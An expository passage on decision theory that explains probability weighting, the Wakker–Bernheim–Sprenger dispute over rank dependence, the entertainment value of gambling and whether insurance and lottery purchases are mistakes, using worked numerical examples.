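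The trade-off method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced in 1996, measures utility first, using two-outcome gambles. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and $40 on tails. The researcher cuts the tails prize to $20 and asks how large the heads prize would have to be to make up for the cut. Suppose the participant answers $130. The researcher then starts from $130 on heads and $40 on tails, makes the same cut and asks again. This time the participant answers $165.

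The rise from $100 to $130 and the rise from $130 to $165 both make up for the same cut, and the weights on heads and tails are the same each time. The two rises must therefore add equal utility, whatever those weights are. In symbols, if W is the weight on heads and 1 − W the weight on tails, then

W × (v(130) − v(100)) = (1 − W) × (v(40) − v(20)) = W × (v(165) − v(130)),

and W cancels out.

The researcher can now measure a weight. $130 is halfway in utility between $100 and $165. The researcher offers the participant a choice between a certain $130 and a gamble that pays $165 with probability p and $100 otherwise, and adjusts p until the participant finds the two equally good. If this happens when p is 65 percent, the weight on a 65 percent chance is 0.5. In 2000, Mohammed Abdellaoui measured utility and weights in this way and still found that people overweighted small probabilities and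 underweighted large ones, so the pattern does not come from assuming a particular utility curve. The method's main weakness is that each question builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake affects all the later measurements.

Separating probability weights from utility matters for predicting what people will do as well as for understanding them. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, give an example in which a household faces a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000 and would pay up to $1,500 for full insurance. Concave utility alone could explain this, but so could a less concave utility curve combined with a weight of 0.10 rather than 0.05 on the loss. If every policy had to leave the first $2,500 of a loss uncovered, the household would pay up to about $1,337 under the first explanation but only about $1,224 under the second, given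 the form of utility used in the example. Both explanations fit the demand for full insurance perfectly, so only further data can show which forecast is right.

### Does the order of outcomes matter?

Bernheim and Sprenger devised a direct test of rank dependence. One of their gambles offered a 40 percent chance of an amount X, a 30 percent chance of $24 and a 30 percent chance of $18. They raised the $24 prize by $5 and measured how much they could cut the $18 prize before participants preferred the original gamble. The larger the cut a participant accepts, the more weight that participant gives to the $24 prize relative to the $18 prize.

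They then varied X. When X is more than $24, the $24 prize is the middle outcome, and the 1992 formula gives it a weight of about 0.16. When X is between $18 and $24, the $24 prize becomes the best outcome and its weight rises to about 0.32, although its probability has not changed. The weight on the $18 prize stays the same. Under the formula, the acceptable cut should therefore be much larger when X is below $24, but it was $4.32, compared with $4.34 when X was above $24.

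Across the gambles tested, standard versions of cumulative prospect theory predicted differences of 22 to 46 percent, but the observed differences were no more than 3 percent. The small differences were not due to participants weighting every probability accurately, because their choices showed unequal weighting when the probabilities changed but the order of the prizes did not.

If weights depend on probability but not on rank, as in the 1979 theory, splitting a prize into two slightly different amounts should make a gamble more attractive. Bernheim and Sprenger also tested this prediction and found that people valued a gamble less when its prize was split. They suggested that people weight each probability separately but also dislike gambles with many possible outcomes, perhaps because these are harder to understand.

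Within months, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* that the experiment had measured rules of thumb instead of preferences. Wakker developed the argument. The participants faced a long series of nearly identical gambles that differed by only a few dollars, so they had little reason to think carefully. The amount X was also the same in both gambles, which made it easy to ignore, and someone who ignores X cannot respond to its rank. Wakker cites earlier experiments that avoided this problem and found rank dependence, including one he helped run in 2007, though it also found some violations of the theory.

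He also objects to the alternative, in which people weight each outcome's probability separately. Suppose a gamble has 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 99 are different amounts just above $1 and one is $0. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, people would value this gamble as highly as a certain $6.90, more than six times the most it could pay.

*Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger, 2022) tried to answer the criticisms of the experiment with seven new versions and about 700 participants. The researchers trained people to understand the probabilities, reduced the number of decisions, raised the prizes up to sixteenfold and included gambles with no common outcome. On average, the acceptable cut again barely changed when X passed the other prize.

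Wakker replied that most of these versions had raised the prizes without raising the differences between them. He pointed to the only version that both paid people for their choices and used a large difference, $20. In that version the acceptable cut changed by about 15 percent, in the opposite direction to the 1992 formula's prediction. The change was only about twice its standard error, so one such result among seven versions could easily be due to chance.

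The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Wakker (2024), responding to a further reply in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, accepts that Bernheim and Sprenger's original data probably violate cumulative prospect theory, but considers this a familiar kind of violation, in which splitting an event changes its total weight. He maintains that no better general theory is available. Neither side disputes that people overweight small probabilities in simple gambles with one prize, and the explanation of insurance and lottery tickets requires only that.

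### A value or a distortion?

Measuring a person's decision weights does not settle how to use them. Anyone advising or acting for that person should respect the weights if they express what the person cares about, but correct for them if they distort the person's judgement.

The case for treating weights as values begins with two choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory does not allow this combination, but people can give a sensible reason for it, which is that only the first choice offers a guaranteed fortune. Rank-dependent weights can represent this concern for the worst outcome,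 as well as a special interest in the best outcome, such as becoming rich, even when it is unlikely.

A large weight may also stand for a feeling that the person expects to have. In one theory of loss aversion, people compare what they get with what they might have got, and falling short hurts more than doing better pleases. For a gamble with two outcomes, this has the same effect as giving the worse outcome a weight of

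p × (1 + Λ × (1 − p)),

where p is its true probability and Λ measures how strongly the person feels such losses. If Λ is 3, a 1 percent chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.040, the same as in the 1992 formula. A homeowner who seems to exaggerate a small risk may therefore be treating its probability accurately and dreading the disappointment. This feeling alone would not explain the lottery ticket, because it would make losing the draw hurt more.

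*Appendix to Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan et al., 2016) proves that choices among gambles can never separate this kind of loss aversion, which concerns a person's feelings, from rank-dependent weighting, which concerns how they treat probabilities. For any amount of loss aversion, there is a weighting function that produces exactly the same choices, however many outcomes the gambles have.

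The case for distortion rests partly on how easily the weights change. If people value a gamble less because its prize has been split into two almost equal amounts, they are probably responding to the description, since what they stand to win has hardly changed. Ryan Oprea found similar patterns in tasks that involved no risk, which would suggest that they come from the difficulty of the calculation. Critics replied that the patterns seemed to disappear at the median once the critics excluded participants who had made mistakes in training. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) showed that the patterns remained in the average.

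People would also reject some of what their own weights imply. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14. Someone who bought 1,000 separate chances at that price would spend $14,000, win back about $5,000 and be almost certain to lose at least $6,000. Hardly anyone would accept the whole package. But a person who applied the same weights to the package as a whole would also turn it down, so the refusal does not quite prove that the weights are mistaken. The error may be to consider each gamble in isolation, and someone who faces such a gamble only once may not be making an error.

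Part of the extra weight a person gives to small probabilities may express a real concern, while the rest is a distortion. After reflection, people can easily defend wanting a guaranteed minimum, but not a preference that depends on how someone has divided up a prize. A large weight inferred from real purchases may also reflect a false belief about the odds.

The difference can be large for anyone choosing on another person's behalf. Suppose the insurance in the example costs $300, and a person buys it because they give the 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 a weight of 0.040. If that weight expresses what they value, the policy is worth about $397 to them and leaves them $97 better off. If the weight is purely a distortion, and they value money in proportion, the policy is worth $100 and leaves them $200 worse off. Even a program that predicted their choices perfectly could not determine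 from those choices alone whether to buy the policy for them.

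## Are gamblers paying for enjoyment?

A cautious person who knows the odds and weighs them correctly may still buy a lottery ticket because they enjoy playing. The ticket's entertainment value is what they get from playing, apart from any money they might win.

### A pleasure the axioms leave out

When John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from axioms in 1944, they wondered whether they had left out the pleasure or displeasure of taking a chance. They thought the axiom that came closest to excluding it was the one that makes people indifferent between a two-stage draw and a single draw with the same overall odds. Someone who enjoys suspense might well prefer two stages. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's conclusion that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be "formulated free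 of contradiction on this level". Fellner, in *An Operational Approach to Uncertainty, Utility, and Subjective Probability*, considered this a large sacrifice for a simple theory, because it leaves out how people react to uncertainty.

Paul Samuelson thought it ridiculous to infer a wiggly utility curve from insurance and lottery tickets, according to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017). He said that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal. (Dostoyevsky lost heavily at roulette, while Pascal helped found probability theory.) According to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), Samuelson wrote three papers attacking the axioms of expected utility theory in the spring of 1950, but firmly supported the theory by 1952. Savage had persuaded him in a letter, arguing that if one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and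 sometimes better, any sane person would prefer it.

Starmer describes how Samuelson then defended the theory. If two options lead to the same result when a coin lands tails, the choice between them makes no difference in that case, so a person can ignore tails when choosing. This argument is persuasive about the results, since only one of them can happen, but less so about suspense, which people feel while both are still possible.

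### A little fun added to ordinary caution

In 1993 John Conlisk kept an ordinary concave utility curve and added a small, separate utility of gambling. The added term has to stay small, and as Diecidue and colleagues explain, it can then affect decisions about small stakes but not large ones. *Something for Nothing* (2012) groups Conlisk's model with a 1998 model that also treats gambling as something people consume.

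A fair coin toss shows why. For a person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the risk in a $10 toss is as bad as losing a tenth of a cent. The equivalent loss is 10 cents for a $100 toss, $10 for a $1,000 toss and about $1,010 for a $10,000 toss, so it grows about a hundredfold each time the stake grows tenfold. If the toss provides 50 cents' worth of fun at any stake, the person will accept stakes of up to about $224 and refuse larger ones. The person would still accept small stakes and refuse large ones if the fun grew with the stake, as long as it grew more slowly than the equivalent loss.

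This fits Markowitz's observation that people generally refuse even bets unless the sums are trivial, which was hard to explain with Friedman and Savage's curve. But people also turn down small bets that favour them, such as an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Conlisk's model can allow for this only if some gambles aren't enjoyable.

The model also fits the two purchases in the example. With logarithmic utility, the $110 premium costs the person

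ln 50,000 − ln 49,890 ≈ 0.002202,

while going without insurance has an expected cost of

0.01 × (ln 50,000 − ln 40,000) ≈ 0.002231.

The policy is therefore worth buying at the true odds, even if it has no entertainment value. Spending $2 on the ticket lowers utility by about 0.00004 units. Winning would add about 3.04 units, so a one-in-a-million chance of winning adds about 0.00000304, which leaves a shortfall of about 0.000037. At this level of wealth a dollar is worth 1/50,000 of a unit, or 0.00002, so the shortfall is equivalent to about $1.85. The chance of winning is worth the other 15 cents of the price, and the person buys the ticket if playing is worth at least $1.85.

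This pleasure has to come from the lottery, not from risk in general. The person would pay at most about $111.45 for the insurance, $1.45 more than it costs. If going uninsured gave them the same $1.85 worth of excitement as the ticket, they would not buy the policy.

Most people presumably feel dread about a fire, not excitement. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that gambling itself could have negative utility at low and moderate levels of wealth and positive utility at high levels, which would explain why people both insure and gamble. Dread worth about $15 would also explain why someone pays $40 to insure against a 5 percent chance of losing $500, an expected loss of $25. But if the only evidence for the dread is that people buy the policy, the explanation is circular.

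### Choosing a plainly worse gamble

Diecidue and colleagues turned the idea into a formal theory. A person values a sure amount x at v(x) but values a gamble at its expected utility under a different function, u. When choosing between gambles, the person follows expected utility theory exactly. The difference between the two functions matters only when one of the options is a sure amount. If u is higher than v, the person enjoys gambling, and if it is lower, they dislike it.

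The theory can explain some odd behaviour in casinos, where people sometimes bet the same amount on odd and on even in a single spin of the roulette wheel. The wheel has 37 numbers, and zero counts as neither odd nor even. On every other number, one bet wins what the other loses. On zero, both lose. The player therefore cannot win money and may lose some. Suppose v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, so that being in the game is worth $1. Betting X dollars on each side is then worth

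1 − 2X/37,

which is positive for any stake below $18.50. With $5 on each side, the player loses 27 cents on average and has a dollar's worth of fun.

This choice breaks a rule called stochastic dominance, which requires that improving one of a gamble's outcomes without changing the others makes the gamble better. Diecidue and colleagues proved that a person in their theory always obeys the rule only if u and v can be the same function, so that gambling has no utility of its own. This is because the rule requires the person to prefer a gamble that pays $101 with a tiny probability and $100 otherwise to a certain $100. As the probability of $101 shrinks towards zero, the value of the gamble approaches u(100), so u(100) cannot be less than v(100). If the unlikely outcome is $99 instead, the rule requires the person to prefer the certain $100, so u(100) cannot be more than v(100) either. The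 same result holds if the person weights probabilities as in cumulative prospect theory.

People might instead reject an option they can see is plainly worse, and follow the theory only in less obvious cases. Their preferences could then be circular, a problem the first version of prospect theory also had.

The roulette player may not have made a mistake, because the bet on odd and even is worse than not betting only if money is all that matters. Someone who buys a cinema ticket also ends the evening with less money whatever happens, and nobody considers that irrational.

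### What is there to enjoy?

A lottery ticket may provide some kinds of enjoyment without others. One kind is suspense, which lasts only while the result is coming in. To measure what suspense is worth to players, a lottery could sell two tickets with the same prizes and odds, one with numbers drawn live and one with the result sent by text message. Players who buy for the suspense should pay more for the live draw.

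A person who plays to imagine being rich should buy a ticket for Saturday's draw on Monday, to have more days to daydream, and should be willing to pay less for a draw that takes place at once. They also need only one ticket. In the example, a second ticket for the same draw would add another 15 cents' worth of chance but probably little extra daydreaming. Someone who regularly buys 20 tickets for one draw must have another reason for most of them.

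Some people play for company, as in an office syndicate. They should be less likely to keep playing after they change jobs. But other members may play because they are afraid of being the only one left out when their colleagues win, and they would also stop after changing jobs.

The thrill of winning is different because only winners feel it. To add $1.85 to the value of a one-in-a-million ticket, the thrill would have to be worth $1.85 million. It more plausibly explains why people buy scratch cards, which offer frequent small prizes. A lottery could test this by moving money from the jackpot to small prizes, without changing the average payout, and seeing whether sales rise. We could not distinguish the thrill from a higher utility for the prize money using purchase records alone, just as we cannot separate enjoyment from convex utility using betting odds alone.

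### Lottery tickets, cinema tickets and savings

In a 1986 survey in California, about half of lottery players said they played for money and half for fun, and poorer players were more likely to say money. More recently, researchers have used surveys to try to estimate how much of the demand for lottery tickets comes from enjoyment.

Sales data provide some indirect evidence. Melissa Kearney found in 2002 that lotteries sold more tickets when the average return was higher, so players respond to the money. They also preferred games that let them pick more numbers, which suggests that they enjoy picking, though some may believe that it improves their chances.

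Blalock, Just and Simon (2004), in *Hitting the Jackpot or Hitting the Skids*, tested one version of the entertainment explanation, that people who become poor buy lottery tickets because they can no longer afford more expensive fun. They reasoned that if this were true, cinema ticket sales should also rise with poverty, because the cinema is cheap entertainment too. The rival explanation was that poor people play out of desperation, because they see no other way to become much richer.

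Blalock and colleagues compared annual lottery and cinema sales in 39 US states between 1990 and 2002, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. When a state's poverty rate rose by one percentage point, lottery sales rose by about $2.30 per person, while cinema sales hardly changed. They concluded that desperation explained lottery sales better than enjoyment did.

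The comparison assumes that people who can no longer afford expensive entertainment will spend more on both lottery and cinema tickets. But a cinema ticket costs more than a lottery ticket, so some people may give up the cinema and play the lottery instead. Others may replace more expensive entertainment with the cinema, and the two changes could cancel out in cinema sales. The lottery may also offer a different kind of entertainment, because it lets people imagine paying off their debts and a film does not. This daydream may be most valuable to people who have just become poor, in which case desperation would be one source of their enjoyment.

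Other results do not fit the idea that people play simply out of desperation. Lottery sales fell by about $7 per person when the unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, and the rise in sales came mainly from increases in the number of people just below the poverty line, not far below it. The data are state totals, so they do not show whether the people who became poor bought more tickets. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that lottery tickets and cinema tickets are not interchangeable, but weak evidence about whether players enjoy the lottery.

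Prize-linked savings accounts remove most of the cost of gambling. Savers can withdraw their deposits in full, but the interest goes into a prize draw. Britain has sold a version called Premium Bonds since 1956. A person with concave utility who weights probabilities accurately and gets no enjoyment from the draw itself would prefer ordinary interest with the same average return. Yet in a laboratory experiment published in 2015, Emel Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues found that people were more willing to wait for a payment if the reward for waiting was a chance of a prize than if it was guaranteed interest worth the same on average. The effect was strongest among men, people who played lotteries and people with little in the bank.

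Entertainment value could explain why people choose prize-linked savings accounts, but so could probability weighting. The amount they deposit would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a prize-linked account pays one percentage point less than an ordinary account on average, so each $100 deposited costs the saver $1 a year. If the fun comes from being in the draw, a small deposit provides nearly all of it, and the saver should keep the rest of their money in the ordinary account. Large deposits would suggest that the saver overvalues the chance of winning. Premium Bonds are a poor test of this because some people hold large amounts for the tax-free prizes.

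### Can entertainment value explain anything?

The obvious worry is that an economist can explain any gamble by saying that the person must have enjoyed it. Diecidue and colleagues show that this is literally true if the theory has no restrictions. Suppose a person prefers a certain amount x to a gamble P whenever

W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P),

where W is expected utility and C is the cost of gambling, which is negative if gambling is fun. If C can take any value for each pair of options, it can be chosen to match any set of preferences, even circular ones. Amos Tversky complained in 1967 that this approach "does not yield testable predictions". If C depends only on the gamble, the theory rules out circular preferences but little else. Diecidue and colleagues made it testable by letting C depend only on the certain amount.

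*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines a more general version of the problem, in which an axiom is protected by describing outcomes in more detail. For example, the roulette player obeys Savage's rule if the outcome is "lost $10 and had a good time" instead of "lost $10". But if any detail can be added after the choice, no choice can violate the rule. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep expected utility and put limits on the utility function, though he concedes that changing the theory may be more convenient for some purposes.

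In extracts from their book *Risky Curves*, Daniel Friedman, Mark Isaac, Duncan James and Shyam Sunder (2014) apply a stricter test to theories of risk in general. Each extra parameter must improve predictions outside the data used to fit it. Entertainment value can be tested in this way. Suppose the person in the example would pay up to $2.50 for the ticket. If they have logarithmic utility and know the odds, the fun of playing must be worth about $2.35 to them. Now suppose the lottery doubles the chance of winning to two in a million and tells everyone. If the fun does not depend on the odds, the person should pay only about 15 cents more, or $2.65. If they were instead willing to pay $2.50 because they overweighted the chance, the 1992 formula implies that they should now pay about $3.80. If they had overestimated the chance, and their estimate also doubles, they should pay about $5.

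A price near $3.80 or $5 would be evidence against the entertainment explanation only if the economist had said beforehand how much the fun depends on the odds.

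## Is one of the purchases a mistake?

The last of the four explanations is that the buyer has made a mistake, such as overestimating the chance of winning.

People can go wrong in at least four ways. They may hold a false belief about the odds. They may know the odds but reason badly from them. They may perceive the numbers imprecisely, much as they might misjudge a distance. Or they may accidentally pick an option they do not prefer.

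### How wrong would the buyer have to be?

For the person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the $110 policy is worth buying at the true odds, so only the ticket needs explaining. Suppose they believe that the chance of winning is q. They buy the ticket if

q × ln 1,049,998 + (1 − q) × ln 49,998 ≥ ln 50,000.

Solving for q gives

q ≥ (ln 50,000 − ln 49,998) / (ln 1,049,998 − ln 49,998) ≈ 0.0000400 / 3.04 ≈ 0.0000131,

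or about 1 in 76,000. The true chance is 1 in 1,000,000, so the person has to overestimate it about thirteenfold.

Experience would do little to correct that error, even though it sounds large. Someone who buys one ticket a week for 50 years enters about 2,600 draws. Even if the chance of winning each draw were 1 in 76,000, they would have about a 97 percent chance of never winning. They should therefore expect a lifetime of losing tickets under either belief.

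A much smaller error would explain paying a realistic price for insurance. An insurer that pays out 62 cents of each premium dollar would charge about $161 to cover an average loss of $100. The person would refuse to pay that if they knew the chance of losing $10,000 was 1 percent. They would agree if they thought it was at least 1.45 percent, and few homeowners could tell a 1 percent risk from a 1.45 percent one.

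### Bad reasoning and slips

A buyer may know the printed odds and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The best-known example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number that hasn't come up recently is due. In 1993 Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook reported that players of a Maryland numbers game bet much less on a number just after it had won, and took months to return to it. This mistake mostly affects which numbers people pick, and gives them a reason to play only if they think they can improve their chances by picking a number that is due.

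People may also misjudge how small chances add up. If each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, someone who buys one a week for 50 years buys 2,600 tickets and has about a 1 in 385 chance of ever winning. A player who feels that 50 years of playing must eventually bring a win has the arithmetic wrong, even if they know the odds of a single draw.

Random slips are a weaker explanation. Suppose the person follows the formula for pairwise comparisons described earlier, with each dollar of advantage counting as half a point. The ticket costs $1.85 more than it is worth to them, so they buy it 28 percent of the time. The policy is worth $1.45 more than it costs, so they fail to buy it 33 percent of the time. Under this formula, people never choose the worse of two options more often than the better one, so random slips do not explain someone who renews the policy every year and buys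 a ticket every week.

### How noise can look like a preference

Random errors in people's answers can shift the average in a consistent direction. Suppose 100 people all think that a 10 percent chance of $25 is worth $2.50, but 20 of them have stopped paying attention and choose an amount at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, which raises the group's average to $4.50. If the chance of winning is 90 percent, the attentive answer is $22.50 and the group's average is $20.50. The group seems to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, although none of its members does. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn makes this point on the blog Data Colada. Random answers distort the averages for losses in the same way, so careless answers can produce the whole fourfold pattern.

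Noise can also affect people who are paying attention. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) proposed that the mind registers a sum of money imprecisely and compensates by drawing on its experience of usual sums. The best estimate then lies between the imprecise impression and the usual sum, so large amounts seem smaller than they are and small amounts seem larger.

In their model, the noise acts on the logarithm of each amount. If the true ratio between a prize X and a certain amount C is X/C, the typical perceived ratio is (X/C)^k, where

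k = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

Here σ² is the variance of the log amounts that the person expects to meet, and ν² is the variance of the noise. With no noise, k is 1. A person who cares only about the average payout will usually take a chance p of winning X over a certain C when p × (X/C)^k is more than 1, or in other words when

X/C > (1/p)^(1/k).

Khaw, Li and Woodford offered people a choice between a 58 percent chance of a prize and a smaller certain sum. Without noise, a prize of about $17.20 would match a certain $10. If k is 0.8, the prize has to be about $19.80, so the person looks averse to risk even though their utility is a straight line and they make the best use they can of imprecise impressions. The model also predicts that choices depend on the ratio between the amounts, not their size, which fits the caution about small bets that concave utility could not explain.

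But imprecise perception of money makes our two purchases harder to explain. A $10,000 loss would seem smaller relative to a $110 premium, and a $1,000,000 prize would seem smaller relative to $2, so the person would be less likely to buy either one. Imprecise perception can explain both purchases only if it also affects probabilities, making a tiny chance seem closer to a middling one.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) studied noise of this kind. They asked people to value gambles and then to state how sure they were of their own valuations. They called a person's doubt about which choice is best for them cognitive uncertainty. In a simple version of their explanation, an unsure person mixes the stated probability p with a default d, giving a weight of

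λp + (1 − λ)d,

where λ is lower for people who are less sure. If the default is 50 percent and λ is 0.8, a 5 percent chance has a weight of 14 percent, and a 95 percent chance has a weight of 86 percent. With value proportional to money, these chances of winning $100 are worth $14 and $86. The median answers in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment were $14 and $78.

Enke and Graeber found that people who reported more uncertainty responded less to changes in probability, and that making the gambles more complex had a similar effect. But the formula cannot hold for lottery tickets. With the same values, it gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 10 percent, which would make our $2 ticket worth $100,000.

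People can also doubt a choice that isn't a mistake. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, asked people how confident they were after choosing between gambles and safer options. People took the safer option in 78 percent of the choices where they rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, and in 43 percent of the others. If low confidence marks a mistake, then people truly prefer the safer option and are wrong to choose the gamble.

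In a further experiment, people rated reasons for being less than fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. Reasons that implied a poorly made decision, such as relying on a doubtful shortcut, were top-rated for only 22 percent of these choices. That share rose to 38 percent with a more precise confidence question that Enke and others had used. Low confidence may still predict how people respond to probabilities, but it is a poor guide to which choices they would want to reverse.

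### Lotteries without the risk

Another way to look for mistakes is to remove the risk and see whether the apparent attitude to risk remains. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, did this with sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one task, 10 boxes contained $25 each and 90 were empty. Under the lottery rule, a computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents, so the participant had a 10 percent chance of $25. Under the other rule, it added up the contents of all the boxes and paid out the total divided by 100, so the participant received $2.50 for certain.

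Oprea called the riskless version a deterministic mirror. It shows the same boxes as the lottery and requires similar information processing, but it has a correct value. A cautious person and a gambler should both value it at $2.50.

Each participant valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, and the set that came first was chosen at random. Ten of the lotteries offered gains or losses of $25 with probabilities from 10 to 90 percent. The other two were coin tosses that combined a gain with a loss. For most tasks, participants chose between the boxes and a list of guaranteed amounts that rose in steps of $1. The main version had 184 participants, and earlier runs and variations brought the total to 673.

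People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and they did the same with the matching fractions in mirrors, which were paid for certain. In the main version, the fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. Participants whose valuations strayed further from the average payout in mirrors also tended to stray further in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14 percent of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, as a pure taste for risk would predict.

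Easier numbers made little difference, so difficulty with multiplication was not the main cause. Oprea suggested that people used shortcuts to avoid the effort of setting up the problem. Among students who played for five times as much money, the fourfold pattern was weaker overall, but still 82 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea concluded that these apparent attitudes to risk are largely mistakes, and that policymakers should not treat them as evidence of what people want.

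### Were the participants confused?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that the experiment mostly measured confusion. Three quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median mirror valuation was correct, but the median lottery valuation still followed prospect theory.

They also checked whether participants valued a 90 percent chance of $25 more highly than a 10 percent chance of it. According to Data Colada, 21 percent valued the 10 percent chance more highly, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Even among participants who answered every comprehension question correctly, the figure was 12.4 percent. This much noise could explain much of what Oprea's experiment found without explaining much of what earlier experiments found.

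Oprea replied that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on. The error rate fell by more than half over the mirror questions, and only 10 percent of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. People who made more errors in training also showed stronger patterns in the lotteries, which mistaking mirrors for lotteries could not explain. Oprea interpreted the errors as a sign of low effort. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also held among people who had made no errors.

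Random answers could account for some of this evidence. If a fifth of participants answer at random, the average value of the $2.50 mirror rises to $4.50 while the median stays at $2.50, which is the kind of gap the two sides were arguing about. On a scale from $0 to $25, 90 percent of random answers to this mirror would be too high, so random answers could also help produce the pattern Oprea pointed out, that about 75 percent of the deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. People who answer carelessly in one half of an experiment are also likely to do so in the other, which would create a correlation between the halves. Both sides accept that measurement error can look like probability weighting, but they disagree about how much of the earlier evidence it explains.

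Simple choices avoid this problem because someone choosing at random will take each option half of the time, whether the choice is between $2.50 and a 10 percent chance of $25 or between $22.50 and a 90 percent chance of $25. Wu ran an experiment of this type and found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. The results only partly supported prospect theory, since only about half of the participants took the 10 percent gamble. Ferdinand Vieider, however, found that people made nearly identical choices with mirrors and with lotteries.

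Bernheim and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with more than 4,000 participants. People chose between a certain amount and a chance of winning $30. The certain amount was $1 more than the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half, so a person who cared only about the average would choose the certain amount half the time. In the riskless version, a calculation such as 0.8 × $30 replaced the gamble, and people who chose it received the answer for certain. One later experiment used a payment rule like Oprea's, which paid the total of the amounts on all the tickets in a bag, divided by 100.

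| Version | Took the certain amount, real gamble | Took the simply stated amount, no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 76% | 64% |
| Participants first wrote down what each option paid | 74% | 55% |
| Reminder that the task had no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Payment rule like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Payment rule like Oprea's, with a reminder | 76% | 53% |

The original tasks seem to support Oprea, because people avoided the calculated amount even when it carried no risk. But when the researchers made it clearer that there was no risk, most of this apparent caution disappeared, while caution about real gambles hardly changed.

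The participants' written descriptions help to explain why. In 12 percent of the riskless tasks, participants described at least one option as risky. They took the simply stated amount in 71 percent of those tasks, compared with 53 percent of the others. Participants who made no comprehension errors were also slightly more cautious about real gambles than those who made errors (77 against 71 percent). If comprehension errors simply identified people who take shortcuts everywhere, the participants who made errors should have been more cautious, as in Oprea's data.

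These results are good evidence that people's caution about modest gambles is not just a mistake in riskless arithmetic. They are less informative about lottery tickets, because the experiments did not measure how highly people value small chances, and the smallest chance on offer was 2 percent. In the final version, participants still chose the smaller amount in 27 percent of the riskless tasks, but their errors no longer resembled an attitude to risk.

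### A mistake by what standard?

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that mirrors can produce these patterns but argues that complexity helps explain probability weighting rather than replacing it. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general features of perception, such as sensitivity to changes in brightness and temperature, and never limited those features to risk. They also wrote in 1979 that their decision weights must have "normatively unacceptable consequences".

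Oprea and Wakker disagree partly about what "preference" means. Oprea uses the word for the ranking that reflects what is good for a person, so a mistaken choice does not reveal a preference. Wakker follows the more common usage in economics, in which a preference is whatever a person's choices reveal, sensible or not. Both can agree that someone overweights a small chance and that doing so is a mistake, but only Wakker would call the overweighting a preference.

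Changing the terminology does not settle which choices are mistakes. With a mirror, the standard is easy to accept because hardly anyone wants to give up money for nothing. But a lottery ticket has no single correct value for everyone. The calculation that the buyer must overestimate the odds thirteenfold assumed logarithmic utility and no pleasure in playing. If the same person had the three-line utility curve, or got $1.85 worth of fun from playing, they would buy the ticket even knowing the true odds, and it would not be a mistake.

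Bernheim and colleagues try to base the standard on the person's own aims. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to find the best option, would choose differently. A buyer who misread the odds printed on the ticket may have made an improvable choice, while one who had no way of learning the odds may have done as well as anyone could with the information available.

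This definition leaves little room for saying that people want the wrong things. Bernheim and colleagues consider the claim that people who have a lot of sugary drinks care too little about their health. They argue that the evidence for such claims usually shows that people don't know the risks or don't think about them. If someone understands all the consequences and still prefers the drink, no further fact will show that the choice is a mistake. The same is true of a ticket buyer who understands the odds, has a realistic idea of what a million dollars would change, and still wants the ticket.

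A false belief does not always lead to a bad purchase. Someone who wrongly thinks the chance of winning is 1 in 50,000, but gets $5 worth of fun from playing, should buy the ticket even after learning the true odds.

A choice that could be improved may still be reasonable for the person who makes it. Our buyer loses the equivalent of $1.85 by taking a ticket they do not enjoy, but they might give up more than that by spending an hour learning to think clearly about tiny probabilities. An adviser who already knew how to do the calculation could still help them avoid the loss.

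## Can racetrack odds separate love of risk from misjudged chances?

Racetracks provide some of the best data on risky choices outside the laboratory. With records of thousands of races, a researcher can compare the odds on horses with how often horses at those odds win. A similar comparison is much harder for house fires or jackpots.

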